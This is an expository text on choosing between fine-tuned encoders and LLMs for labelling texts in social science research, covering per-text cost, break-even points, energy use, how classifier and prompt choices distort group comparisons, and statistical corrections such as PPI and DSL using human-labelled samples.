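The extra cost of asking an LLM ten questions about each text instead of one depends on the price per query and the number of texts. The main cost of an encoder is usually labeling its training texts, while an LLM provider charges for every text the model classifies.

### Four standard datasets at January 2026 prices

In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) measured what both methods cost to run, using three fine-tuned encoders and two LLMs, prompted at first without examples, on four English datasets. IMDB has whole film reviews and SST-2 has single sentences from film reviews, both to be classified as positive or negative. AG News has news items on four topics, and DBPedia has short descriptions of things in 14 categories, such as companies, athletes and plants.

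Each cell gives macro-F1, the median time per text in milliseconds, and the cost of a million texts:

| Model | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.934; 480 ms; $25 | 0.944; 147 ms; $8 | 0.944; 197 ms; $10 | 0.994; 203 ms; $11 |
| RoBERTa | 0.948; 622 ms; $33 | 0.936; 133 ms; $7 | 0.946; 189 ms; $10 | 0.993; 206 ms; $11 |
| DistilBERT | 0.927; 235 ms; $12 | 0.935; 98 ms; $5 | 0.941; 108 ms; $6 | 0.994; 133 ms; $7 |
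| GPT-4o | 0.961; 345 ms; $843 | 0.870; 377 ms; $192 | 0.879; 411 ms; $276 | 0.961; 406 ms; $463 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.965; 1,313 ms; $1,175 | 0.918; 1,394 ms; $327 | 0.914; 1,435 ms; $441 | 0.988; 1,128 ms; $752 |

The F1 scores are weak evidence of how well the models classify moral language. People rarely disagree about whether a news item is about sport, and the encoders had between 25,000 and 560,000 training texts, far more than most projects on contested labels can collect. The money, time and energy figures apply better to moral language because they depend on the length of the text and the prompt, not on how much people disagree.

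The encoders ran on rented servers with two virtual processors and 2 GB of memory, which cost $53 per million seconds. BERT took 0.147 seconds per SST-2 sentence, so a million sentences cost $7.79 if the server is always busy. GPT-4o cost $192 per million sentences. The prompt and sentence came to 73 tokens, at $2.50 per million tokens, and the answer was one token, at $10 per million.

The LLMs cost 25 to 70 times as much as the most accurate encoder on each dataset. Adding labelled examples to the prompt made them even more expensive. On SST-2, two examples raised Claude's F1 from 0.918 to 0.944 and its cost from $327 to $600. On DBPedia, 14 examples raised Claude's cost from $752 to $2,702, and its F1 fell slightly.

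Valdes Gonzalez writes that the encoders' cost and response time are one to two orders of magnitude lower than the LLMs'. That is about right for cost but exaggerated for response time, since the LLMs mostly took 2 to 14 times as long, and GPT-4o was faster than BERT and RoBERTa on the long IMDB reviews. The slowest answers may matter more to a forum that checks posts before showing them. On AG News, the slowest 1% of answers took more than 4.5 seconds for Claude and more than 0.6 seconds for BERT. A researcher with a fixed collection of texts can send many queries at once, so these delays needn't matter.

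The study also combines the three measures into one score:

utility = (F1 / cost) × e^(−latency / τ)

Here τ sets how much delay the user tolerates. Encoders do much better on this measure, but the ranking mostly reflects price, because within each dataset F1 varies by less than 10% while cost varies about a hundredfold or more. Random guessing would rank above every model in the table because it costs almost nothing.

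### The same queries at late-2026 prices

Valdes Gonzalez expected moderate price cuts not to change the conclusions, but much cheaper LLMs are now on sale. On its *Pricing* page, Anthropic recommends Claude Haiku 5.5 for jobs such as classification, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, compared with $3 and $15 for Sonnet 4.5 in the study. Anthropic also charges half price for batches of queries that can wait for an answer.

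If Haiku 5.5 used as many tokens as Sonnet 4.5 did, a million texts would cost:

| | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate encoder | $33 | $8 | $10 | $11 |
| Sonnet 4.5, January 2026 | $1,175 | $327 | $441 | $752 |
| Haiku 5.5 | $39 | $11 | $15 | $25 |
| Haiku 5.5, in batches | $20 | $5 | $7 | $13 |

Haiku 5.5, run in batches, would be cheaper than the most accurate encoder on three of the four datasets, even if the encoder's training labels were free. DistilBERT would still be slightly cheaper than Haiku on all four. This compares only prices, and the study didn't test Haiku 5.5, which belongs to a cheaper line of models than Sonnet. Encoders might also cost less on hardware that processes many texts together.

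OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives GPT-6 Luna's discounted rate for slower processing as $0.05 and $0.25, the same as Haiku 5.5 in batches. Google charges $0.30 and $2.50 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. At the top of the market, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 and $40, or 80 times as much as Haiku 5.5.

### The number of texts at which the costs are equal

To compare total costs, the encoder's training labels have to be included:

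encoder cost = *L* × *a* × *p* + *T* + *e* × *N*

*L* is the number of training texts, *a* the number of annotators per text, and *p* the price of one annotator's answer. *T* is the cost of training, *e* the cost of running the encoder on one text, and *N* the number of texts to classify.

LLM cost = *c* × *N*, where *c* = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Setting the two equal and solving for *N* gives the break-even point:

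*N** = (*L* × *a* × *p* + *T*) / (*c* − *e*)

The LLM is cheaper below the break-even point *N**, and the encoder is cheaper above it. If *c* is no larger than *e*, the LLM is always cheaper. Both methods also need a human-labelled test set, which adds the same amount to each total and so doesn't change *N**.

Take a project that sorts tweets by the five moral foundations, with these assumptions:

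- **Labels.** There are 2,000 training tweets and 1,000 test tweets, with three annotators each. An annotator needs a minute per tweet to judge all five foundations and earns $15 an hour, so *p* is $0.25. The training labels cost $1,500 and the test labels $750.
- **Encoder.** Training costs $10. Valdes Gonzalez's best encoders needed only one pass over the training data, which took between 2 and 53 minutes on one GPU, so $10 should cover several attempts. Running the encoder costs $10 per million tweets.
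- **LLM.** Each query has 250 tokens of instructions and 50 tokens of tweet, and the five answers take 40 tokens. A million tweets then cost $50 with Haiku 5.5 and $4,000 with Fable 5.2.

The break-even point is 1,510 / (50 − 10), or about 38 million tweets, for Haiku 5.5. For Fable 5.2 it is about 378,000. The totals, including the test set, are:

| Tweets to classify | Encoder | Haiku 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
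|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $2,260 | $751 | $790 |
| 1 million | $2,270 | $800 | $4,750 |
| 100 million | $3,260 | $5,750 | $400,750 |

For 10,000 tweets, the test set accounts for nearly all of the LLM's cost, so a researcher might as well use the best model available. At a million tweets, Haiku 5.5 costs about a third as much as the encoder, and Fable 5.2 about twice as much. At 100 million, Fable 5.2 is too expensive for most projects, but Haiku 5.5 still costs less than twice as much as the encoder. These costs exclude the wages of whoever writes the prompt or trains the encoder.

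Chen and colleagues published costs for GPT-4o-mini that we can use to check these assumptions. They report $0.068 for tweets and $0.072 for Reddit comments "per 1K input tokens", which can't be right, because the model cost $0.15 per million input tokens. The figures are consistent with a price per 1,000 texts. Reddit comments are about 22 tokens longer than tweets on average, and 22,000 extra tokens would cost about a third of a cent, close to the reported difference. So they paid about $68 per million tweets. Our cost model gives $69 per million, assuming 300 input tokens and 40 output tokens per tweet at GPT-4o-mini's prices ($0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens).

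At that rate, GPT-4o-mini could label the entire Twitter corpus for about $2.40. The 128,418 human annotations that Ren and colleagues used from that corpus would cost about $32,000 at 25 cents each.

Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost of fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini, at $0.33 for 50 examples, $0.63 for 300, $19 for 3,000 and $39 for 30,000. These are rough figures at best, since the step from 300 to 3,000 examples multiplies the cost by 30 although both runs made three passes over the data. They still support treating training as a minor expense. Three annotators' labels for 30,000 texts would cost $22,500 under the assumptions above, almost 600 times as much as the fine-tuning. (OpenAI has since closed its fine-tuning service to new users.)

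### How the prompt changes the cost

The LLM's side of the calculation depends heavily on how one writes the prompt. The table changes one choice at a time from the basic version above, except where it says otherwise:

| Prompt | Haiku 5.5, per million | Fable 5.2, per million | Break-even with Haiku 5.5 | Break-even with Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $50 | $4,000 | 38 million | 378,000 |
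| In batches | $25 | $2,000 | 101 million | 759,000 |
| One query per foundation | $120 | $9,600 | 14 million | 157,000 |
| 300 tokens of written reasoning | $200 | $16,000 | 8 million | 94,000 |
| 2,000 tokens of definitions | $250 | $20,000 | 6 million | 76,000 |
| Definitions, with caching | $48 | $2,450 | 40 million | 619,000 |
| Definitions, with caching, in batches | $24 | $1,225 | 110 million | 1.2 million |

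The third row is calculated assuming five queries of 200 input tokens and 8 output tokens each, because the LLM has to read the tweet and some instructions for every query. In Chen and colleagues' tests, neither asking separate questions nor having the LLM write out its reasoning improved the labels.

Some models don't allow reasoning to be turned off. On OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, the lowest setting for reasoning effort is "low". According to its price list, Google charges for thinking tokens, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, as part of the output. So 40 output tokens may be too low an estimate for a frontier model, and the break-even point for Fable 5.2 may be nearer to 94,000 than 378,000.

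Caching lowers the cost of long instructions. If every prompt begins with the same text, the provider can store its processed form and charge less for reusing it. A million cached tokens cost $0.01 instead of $0.10 to reread with Haiku 5.5, and $0.20 instead of $8 with Fable 5.2. The instructions must come first and the tweet last, because the stored part must be identical in every prompt. Anthropic charges extra to store the text, but for 2,250 tokens the charge is a few cents at most, spread over many queries.

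Caching makes the usual one-line prompts hard to justify on cost. With it, 2,000 tokens of definitions and borderline cases cost about as much as the short prompt without caching on Haiku 5.5, and less on Fable 5.2. The LLMs in the tests on false claims and hate speech weren't given a full coding guide. Providing one is now cheap, though someone still has to write a good one.

### How much the labels cost

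Training is so cheap that the break-even point is almost proportional to the amount spent on labels. These are the results for other amounts, again at 25 cents per annotator and text and with the basic prompt:

| Training labels | Cost of labels | Break-even with Haiku 5.5 | Break-even with Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing corpus | $0 | 250,000 | 2,500 |
| 240 texts, two annotators | $120 | 3.3 million | 33,000 |
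| 2,000 texts, one annotator | $500 | 13 million | 128,000 |
| 2,000 texts, three annotators | $1,500 | 38 million | 378,000 |
| 78,000 texts, three annotators | $58,500 | 1.5 billion | 15 million |

Contested labels favour the LLM on cost because they can require more annotators, which makes the encoder's training data more expensive. One annotator may be enough to recognise a sports article but not an appeal to loyalty. If experts charge $1 per text instead of 25 cents, the break-even point for the original example rises to 150 million tweets with Haiku 5.5 and 1.5 million with Fable 5.2.

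An existing corpus makes the encoder much cheaper, but one from a different source may cost the encoder its accuracy advantage.

The second row matches the training set in Lee and colleagues' test on Reddit replies to false claims. They collected about 22,000 comments per claim, and classifying these with even Fable 5.2 would cost slightly less than labelling 240 comments and training an encoder for each claim. A platform that tracks a new claim every week would have to pay for new training labels each time if it used an encoder, while with an LLM it would mainly have to rewrite the prompt. A test set for each claim would cost the same with either method.

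When a class is rare, the test set is the largest expense. Finding 500 hateful English tweets would require labelling about 260,000 random ones, which would cost $195,000 with three annotators each spending a minute per tweet. Classifying all 375 million tweets and retweets from the day that Tonneau and colleagues studied would cost about $4,000 with the encoder, about $19,000 with Haiku 5.5 and $1.5 million with Fable 5.2. A platform would repeat this every day, so Haiku 5.5 would cost about $5.5 million a year more than the encoder, which is still small compared with the cost of human moderators.

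Labelling by hand also takes time. In the basic example, the annotators work 100 hours on the training set and 50 on the test set, plus any time spent learning the task. The LLM could label all the tweets on the first day, but nobody would know how good the labels were until the test set was ready.

### Watt-hours per text

Zschache and Hartwig (2025), in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, measured the electricity that models used to sort public comments by topic. They used 378 comments that people had sent in during Germany's search for a nuclear waste storage site, which officials had sorted into 14 topics. They trained simple classifiers on half of the comments, tested all models on the other 189, and repeated this with ten random splits. The LLMs got no examples.

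The main test ran on Nvidia H100 GPUs. A program called CodeCarbon estimated the electricity that the GPUs, processors and memory used during classification. These are some of the results, with the energy per text calculated from the totals:

| Model | Accuracy | Wh for 189 texts | Wh per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on short character sequences | 0.41 | under 0.01 | under 0.0001 |
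| Linear classifier on an encoder's vectors | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.0006 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 5.86 | 0.031 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 5.58 | 0.030 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | 48.60 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.51 | 48.66 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama 70B | 0.46 | 702.06 | 3.7 |

The study didn't include a fine-tuned encoder. The closest model it tested was a linear classifier trained on vectors from a frozen encoder with 278 million parameters. It was the most accurate of the 17 models and used about 400 times less energy than Qwen 2.5 72B. A fine-tuned encoder of the same size would do about the same amount of computation per text.

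The accuracy comparison is unfair to the LLMs, though, because their prompt listed the topics only by name and did not explain the abbreviation in two of them, "geoWK" and "Anwendung geoWK" ("application of geoWK").

On four better-known datasets, with 200 training texts each, an LLM was always the most accurate. In predicting the number of stars in a Yelp review, Qwen 2.5 72B reached an accuracy of 0.68, compared with 0.43 for the linear classifier on encoder vectors. For news topics, the best LLM led by only 0.88 to 0.83, and it used 34 Wh on 200 texts, compared with 0.002 Wh. Zschache and Hartwig note that the LLMs may have been trained on these public datasets, which is less likely for the nuclear waste comments.

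Written reasoning wasted by far the most energy. The DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama 70B used 14 times as much energy as the ordinary version and was slightly less accurate. *Green Prompting* (Adamska, Smirnova and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in three LLMs with about 7 billion parameters. GPU energy use had a correlation of 0.9 with response length, while prompt length mattered much less. A long coding guide in the prompt should therefore add little energy compared with a long answer.

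The absolute figures in Zschache and Hartwig's study are uncertain. CodeCarbon recorded power every 15 seconds, but the classifier with encoder vectors finished all 189 texts in 1.6 seconds. The study estimated processor power from the hardware's specifications, which probably made the small classifiers look less efficient than they are. The measurements also leave out training, networks and cooling.

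Energy use also depends on the hardware. Llama 3.1 8B used half as much energy on the older V100 GPUs as on the H100s, because generating such short answers doesn't make good use of the newer chips. The model took about 0.2 seconds per text, which suggests that it processed them one at a time. A commercial service processes many queries together and probably uses less energy for each.

Energy figures for general chatbot queries are a poor guide to the energy used in classification. Adamska and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.96 Wh per query for BLOOM, an older LLM with 176 billion parameters, which is 15 times what Qwen 2.5 72B used per text. Part of the difference probably comes from answer length, since a classifier outputs only a few tokens.

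The price of a commercial LLM sets a rough upper limit on its energy use. In the basic example, classifying a million tweets in batches with Haiku 5.5 would cost $25. If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $25 buys 250 kWh, so the model can't use more than 0.25 Wh per tweet unless Anthropic sells it at a loss. The true figure is presumably much lower, because the price also covers hardware. The same calculation for Fable 5.2 gives a limit of 20 Wh, which is too high to be informative.

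## Thirty-seven social science tasks redone with machine labels

Social scientists usually use labels to compare groups of texts, for example to find out whether British Conservative manifestos take more right-wing positions on the economy than Labour ones. A classifier can label most sentences correctly and still lead to the wrong answer, because its mistakes may be more common in one group than the other.

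In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets and had 18 LLMs label the texts again, with at least five prompts per task. The models came out in 2024 and 2025 and ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The researchers used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts.

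They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with each set of LLM labels. They counted a difference between the groups as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. They counted a conclusion from the LLM labels as wrong if it differed from the one from the human labels.

### Four kinds of wrong conclusion

The names in the first column are standard in statistics. The last column shows what happens if a program assigns labels at random.

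| Error | What goes wrong | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | The LLM labels show a significant difference, but the human labels don't | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Type II | The human labels show a significant difference, but the LLM labels don't | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Type S | Both show a significant difference, but in opposite directions | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Type M | Both show a significant difference in the same direction, but the size is wrong | Off by 41% on average | Off by 77% on average | – |
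| Overall | Half the sum of the first three rows | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. It was between 31% and 35% for the seven strongest models. Llama 3.2 1B did barely better than random labels.

The rates varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech: explicit, implicit or none | 26% | 46% |
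| Hate speech: kind of implicit hate | 34% | 51% |
| Hate speech: group attacked | 39% | 51% |
| Stance on climate change | 23% | 58% |
| Stance in tweets | 25% | 52% |
| Political ideology of news articles | 49% | 58% |
| Political ideology of tweets | 30% | – |
| Relevance of news articles to a topic | 7% | 57% |
| Humour | 2% | 37% |

In 39% of GPT-4o's wrong conclusions, and in over half of its Type I errors, its estimate of the difference did not differ significantly from the human-based one. The conclusions differed only because one estimate was significant at the 5% level and the other was not. But in 28% of the cases where GPT-4o led to the right conclusion, its estimate did differ significantly from the human-based one.

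The hypotheses were also less realistic than Baumann and colleagues suggest. About half relied on information that came with the dataset, such as the writer's gender. A program generated the rest by splitting the texts by length, by keyword or at random, and it chose some keywords because they separated the classes best. A researcher's own questions might produce higher or lower error rates.

### How errors shrink or reverse a difference

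Suppose 10% of group A's texts and 20% of group B's are truly positive, and a classifier has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. In group A, it correctly flags 6% of all texts (0.6 × 10%) and wrongly flags another 9% (0.1 × 90%), so it flags 15% in total. The same calculation gives 20% for group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 10% | 20% | +10 points |
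| Reported, with 10% false positives in both groups | 15% | 20% | +5 points |
| Reported, with 15% false positives in A and 5% in B | 19.5% | 16% | −3.5 points |

When the error rates are the same in both groups, the rule is simple:

reported difference = (recall − false positive rate) × true difference

Here the factor is 0.6 − 0.1, so the difference shrinks by half. With 300 texts in each group, the true difference of 10% against 20% would be significant (p = 0.0005), but the measured difference of 15% against 20% would not be (p = 0.11), which is a Type II error. When the false positive rates differ between the groups, as in the last row, the measured difference can change direction, and a significant difference in the wrong direction is a Type S error.

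High accuracy does not prevent this. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a study of whether a new drug causes more side effects, with a true effect of 1.0. An annotator who got a random 15% of the labels wrong reduced the estimate to 0.62. Another was 93.6% accurate but missed 25% of the side effects among patients on the new drug and only 1% among the rest, which reduced the estimate to 0.37. A third, with 93.8% accuracy and the opposite bias, raised it to 1.43.

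Yang and Wang found the same thing in real data. In one trial, human graders' scores implied that a reading programme had improved pupils' essays by 0.44 on a standard scale. Grades from eight LLMs gave estimates from 0.19 to 0.35, and the model that agreed most with the human graders did not produce the estimate closest to theirs. In a study of Russian state television, labels from some LLMs reproduced the original finding that the news credits officials for good economic news, while labels from others suggested that it blames officials for bad news.

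### Trying one prompt after another

Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that result from the choice of model, prompt or settings, even when the researcher acted in good faith. The name alludes to p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. A researcher who labels data with an LLM can keep the same analysis and change the labels instead.

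Suppose that a researcher has 1,000 tweets that mention Trump and 1,000 that don't, and that 20% of each group actually complain about content moderation. With the first prompt, the LLM has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, so it labels 20% of each group as complaints. The researcher then changes the prompt to ask whether each tweet "suggests" a complaint instead of whether it "makes" one. The LLM now wrongly flags 15% of the Trump tweets that don't complain, perhaps because they are angrier, and nothing else changes. It labels 24% of the Trump tweets as complaints and 20% of the others, a significant difference (p = 0.03). Overall accuracy has fallen only from 84% to 82%, and a reader who saw just the second prompt would have no reason to object to it.

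Trying more prompts makes a false positive (a Type I error) more likely. If each of five prompts had GPT-4o's 26% chance of a false positive, and the errors were independent, at least one prompt would produce one 78% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same texts.

For 94% of the hypotheses without a significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Baumann and colleagues write that "a handful of prompt paraphrases" is enough to make virtually anything look significant, but the 94% comes from about a hundred combinations per task, many of them with weak models. With the seven strongest models, the figure was 70%. It was still 59% when two prompts for the same model had to agree, so repeating an analysis with a second prompt gives little protection against somebody who can choose both.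 Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report all the results.

They also found that the type of prompt hardly predicted which conclusions would be wrong. Their statistical model explained 15% of the variation in errors. More than half of that 15% came from whether the original analysis had found a significant difference. Another 21% came from the task, 10% from how close the result was to the significance threshold, and 8% from the F1 of the labels. Whether the prompt was short or detailed, and whether it included examples, accounted for about 0.1%.

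Wording can still matter despite this result. The analysis compared types of prompt, so it couldn't detect the effect of a particular word, and the effects of different wordings can cancel out on average. The analysis also held F1 constant, although raising F1 is the main way a better prompt would help. For the same model and task, the best and worst prompts differed by more than 10 points of F1 on average. Label wording also made a large difference in the test on Reddit replies to false political claims.

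### The same risk with encoders

The arithmetic above applies to any classifier. Baumann and colleagues didn't test fine-tuned encoders but expect them to carry the same risk, with fewer opportunities for manipulation. Rewording a prompt takes seconds, while changing an encoder means retraining it or moving its threshold.

The clearest evidence on trained classifiers comes from an older paper, *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023), which examined the Perspective API's toxicity scores on 448,000 comments from news sites. The classifier did well by the usual measures, with an accuracy of 92% and an F1 of 0.79, but it wrongly flagged comments as toxic more often when they mentioned the writer's race or ethnicity. Comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic when analyzed with the classifier's labels, but this relationship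 disappeared with human labels.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained text classifiers, and only one had corrected for the classifier's errors. They warn that, contrary to common belief, such errors can exaggerate effects as well as hide them. Even random errors can do this in a regression with several explanatory variables, though in the simplest kind of regression they can only hide real effects.

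These results don't include a rate for encoders comparable to the 31% for LLMs, but the tests on moral foundations allow a rough comparison of how much each classifier would shrink a difference between groups. By the rule above, a difference in loyalty between two groups of tweets would shrink to 57% of its size with the DeBERTa that Skórski and Landowska trained on tweets, and to 29% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A difference in fairness between two groups of tweets would shrink to 39% with a DeBERTa trained on Reddit, and to 51% with Claude.

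An encoder trained on similar texts should therefore miss fewer real differences than a prompted LLM, and one trained on other texts may miss more. These figures assume equal error rates in both groups, but fine-tuning could easily make the rates unequal if the encoder relies on words that one group uses more.

### Correcting the estimate with a random human sample

A researcher doesn't need to know why a classifier is biased in order to remove the bias from an average. Take 100,000 posts, of which a classifier flags 24%. The researcher draws another 400 at random from the same source, and both people and the classifier label them:

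| | People say yes | People say no |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier says yes | 60 | 28 |
| Classifier says no | 12 | 300 |

In this sample, people flag 72 posts (18%) and the classifier flags 88 (22%), so the mean difference between human and machine labels is −4 points. Adding it to the machine average gives the corrected estimate:

24% − 4% = 20%

The correction works no matter how bad the classifier is, because the sample measures the error that the correction removes. But the sample has to be random. If the researcher picked posts that looked interesting, the classifier's error on them might be quite different from its error on the rest.

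Combining the two kinds of label also makes the estimate more precise. Its standard error is 1.6 points, about what 600 human labels would give, compared with 1.9 points for the 400 human labels alone. But if the classifier had disagreed with people on 80 of the 400 posts instead of 40, the corrected estimate would have been less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

The solution is to give the machine labels less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is:

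estimate = λ × machine average + mean of (human label − λ × machine label)

The estimate is the ordinary average of the human labels when λ = 0 and the calculation above when λ = 1. It is unbiased for any fixed λ. In the example, the best λ is about 0.64, which gives an estimate of 19.3%, about as precise as one from 770 human labels alone.

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference (PPI). For a regression, PPI runs the analysis on the machine labels, uses the human-labeled sample to estimate how far those labels have shifted the result, and subtracts that shift.

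Design-based supervised learning (DSL) corrects each text's label before the analysis. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace the label of text *i* with

g_i + (R_i / π_i) × (Y_i − g_i)

Here g_i is a prediction of the human label from the machine label and other information about the text. R_i is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, Y_i is that person's label, and π_i is the probability that the text is chosen for human labelling.

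If people label 100 of 10,000 texts, π_i is 0.01. A text with a prediction of 0.3 keeps that value if nobody labels it. If someone labels it, the value becomes 70.3 for a yes and −29.7 for a no. These values make no sense as labels, but they are the right size for the average because each human-labelled text stands in for 100 texts. Egami and colleagues split the texts into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model is tested on its own training data. A fine-tuned encoder needs the same precaution, because its errors on its training texts are unusually small.

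The probability π_i can differ between texts as long as the researcher knows it and it is never zero. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) used a separate probability for each decade. Confidence-driven inference, the method in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024), sends people more of the texts that the LLM is likely to get wrong. For a rare class such as hate speech, people could label more of the posts that the classifier flags and a small random share of the rest.

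Leaving out the correction can make confidence intervals unreliable even when the labels are good. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues with labels that were 90% accurate, uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

### Fewer false discoveries, more missed effects

Baumann and colleagues tried 21 ways of using a human-labelled sample. Replacing some of the LLM's labels with human ones left the Type I rate at 30% or more. Confidence-driven inference brought it down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL also lowered it a lot. But these corrections missed more effects, with Type II rates up to 60 percentage points higher than for the uncorrected mixture of human and LLM labels.

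Using 100 human labels and no LLM gave a Type I rate of about 10%, which Baumann and colleagues summarise as 100 human annotations outperforming 100,000 LLM annotations at controlling false positives. This is true, but a low Type I rate is unimpressive on its own. Even random labels had a rate of 8%, because an analysis that rarely detects any difference produces few false positives. In the example with 10% and 20% positives, a sample of 50 texts from each group would detect the difference only about 30% of the time.

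A thousand human labels, used on their own, cut the overall error rate to about 20% and did better than every method that involved an LLM. This is surprising, because a well-tuned correction of the LLM's labels shouldn't do worse than the human labels it uses. One reason may be that the datasets had at most 10,000 texts and the human sample could make up as much as 70% of them, so the LLM's labels added little.

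Two other studies found more benefit from corrections. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues compared PPI and DSL on four datasets, using labels from a fine-tuned BERT and three LLMs. They measured how far each estimate was from the one based on all the expert labels, rather than whether it was significant. On average, both methods came closer to that estimate than the expert sample alone did. DSL usually did best, but on British newspaper articles it was worse than using no machine labels. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels, which may partly explain the poor results with 100.

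Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested newer models in November 2026. One of their datasets had 2,974 comments, and they estimated how much the share of hate speech differed between Twitter, YouTube and Reddit. They also compared an LLM's single chosen category with the probabilities that it gave when asked for one per category. The table shows the typical error of the estimates in percentage points:

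| Labels used | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM only, category | 4.86 | 5.51 | 3.26 |
| LLM only, probabilities | 4.62 | 5.16 | 3.84 |
| 300 human-labelled comments only | 5.23 | 5.23 | 5.23 |
| Both, simple PPI, category | 5.99 | 5.67 | 6.25 |
| Both, simple PPI, probabilities | 5.78 | 4.84 | 5.62 |
| Both, DSL, category | 4.86 | 4.81 | 4.81 |
| Both, DSL, probabilities | 4.81 | 4.66 | 4.78 |

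DSL did better than the human labels alone with all three models, and using probabilities always helped a little when a correction was applied. The gain is modest, since labelling about 80 more comments by hand would also reduce the error from 5.23 to 4.66. The simple form of PPI, which gave the LLM's labels full weight (λ = 1), did worse than the human labels alone in five of the six cases.

Qwen's uncorrected labels had the smallest error of all. But the error in uncorrected labels comes from bias, which doesn't shrink as the collection grows. Without human labels, a researcher also couldn't have known that Qwen was a better choice here than Claude.

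### When an LLM may replace annotators

Baumann and colleagues also reviewed 93 papers about using LLMs to label texts for social science, and 85 of them recommended it, at least under some conditions. One good reason is that fast, cheap labels let researchers study small differences and rare topics that a few hundred human labels would not reveal. Error rates were also low on easy tasks. They fell as models got larger, though Llama's overall rate fell by only 5 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, is now far behind the best models.

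The comparison was also somewhat unfair to LLMs, because it treated the human labels as free of error. To justify this, Baumann and colleagues removed the texts on which annotators disagreed. They didn't measure how many conclusions would change if a second team of people labelled the texts, and on contested labels that number could be large. The removal also weakens their finding that human agreement doesn't predict an LLM's error rate, because it left only five tasks with less than perfect measured agreement.

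A fairer standard might be whether an LLM does as well as one of the annotators it would replace. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns this into a statistical test, similar to Bulla and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with six annotators. The researcher leaves out one annotator and checks, for each text, whether that person's label or the LLM's better fits the remaining annotators' labels. If the annotator does at least as well as the LLM on 85% of texts, and the LLM does at least as well as the annotator on 80%, the annotator's advantage is 5 percentage points.

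Because an LLM is much cheaper than an annotator, the test allows it a margin, which Baumann and colleagues set at 10 points. The LLM beats an annotator if the data show with statistical confidence that the annotator's advantage is smaller than this margin. If the annotator's advantage were 5 points and the two tied on 65% of the texts, showing this would take about 380 texts. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

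The original test requires all annotators to have labelled the same texts, which rules out many datasets, including the Twitter corpus of moral foundations. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each text, replaces one of them with the LLM's label and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. Across 18 LLMs and 20 datasets, the LLMs passed in about half of the setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task. The test often needed only about 100 texts.

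Passing either test supports replacing one annotator, but replacing all of them requires stronger evidence. If three people independently mislabel a random 20% of texts each, their majority is wrong on only about 10%. Asking one LLM three times would mostly repeat its mistakes. An LLM can also agree with people as often as they agree with one another and still make most of its errors in one group. When Baumann and colleagues ran the original test on their five tasks with imperfect annotator agreement, LLMs that matched the annotators better usually led to fewer wrong conclusions, but passing the test did not guarantee correct ones.

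### Getting the same labels again

Other researchers can check a result only if they can reproduce its labels. Baumann and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the LLMs' answers, to 0. Even then, a hosted model can occasionally give a different answer to the same query, because other queries the computer is processing can cause tiny rounding differences.

Random changes of this kind matter mainly for borderline results. If a second run randomly changed 2% of the labels, in either direction, in each of two groups of 1,000 texts, the difference between the groups would typically move by about 0.6 percentage points. That could turn a p-value of 0.06 into 0.03, but it couldn't create a large effect.

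Changing models is a bigger problem, because different models make different systematic errors. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that some models are too lenient towards harmful content and others label opinions neutral too often, so switching models halfway through a project could reverse its conclusion. A researcher may switch without noticing, because a company can point a model's name to a different version. When Baumann and colleagues ran their tests, "gpt-4o" pointed to a version from August 2024. Specifying the dated version avoids an accidental switch, but only until the company withdraws that version.

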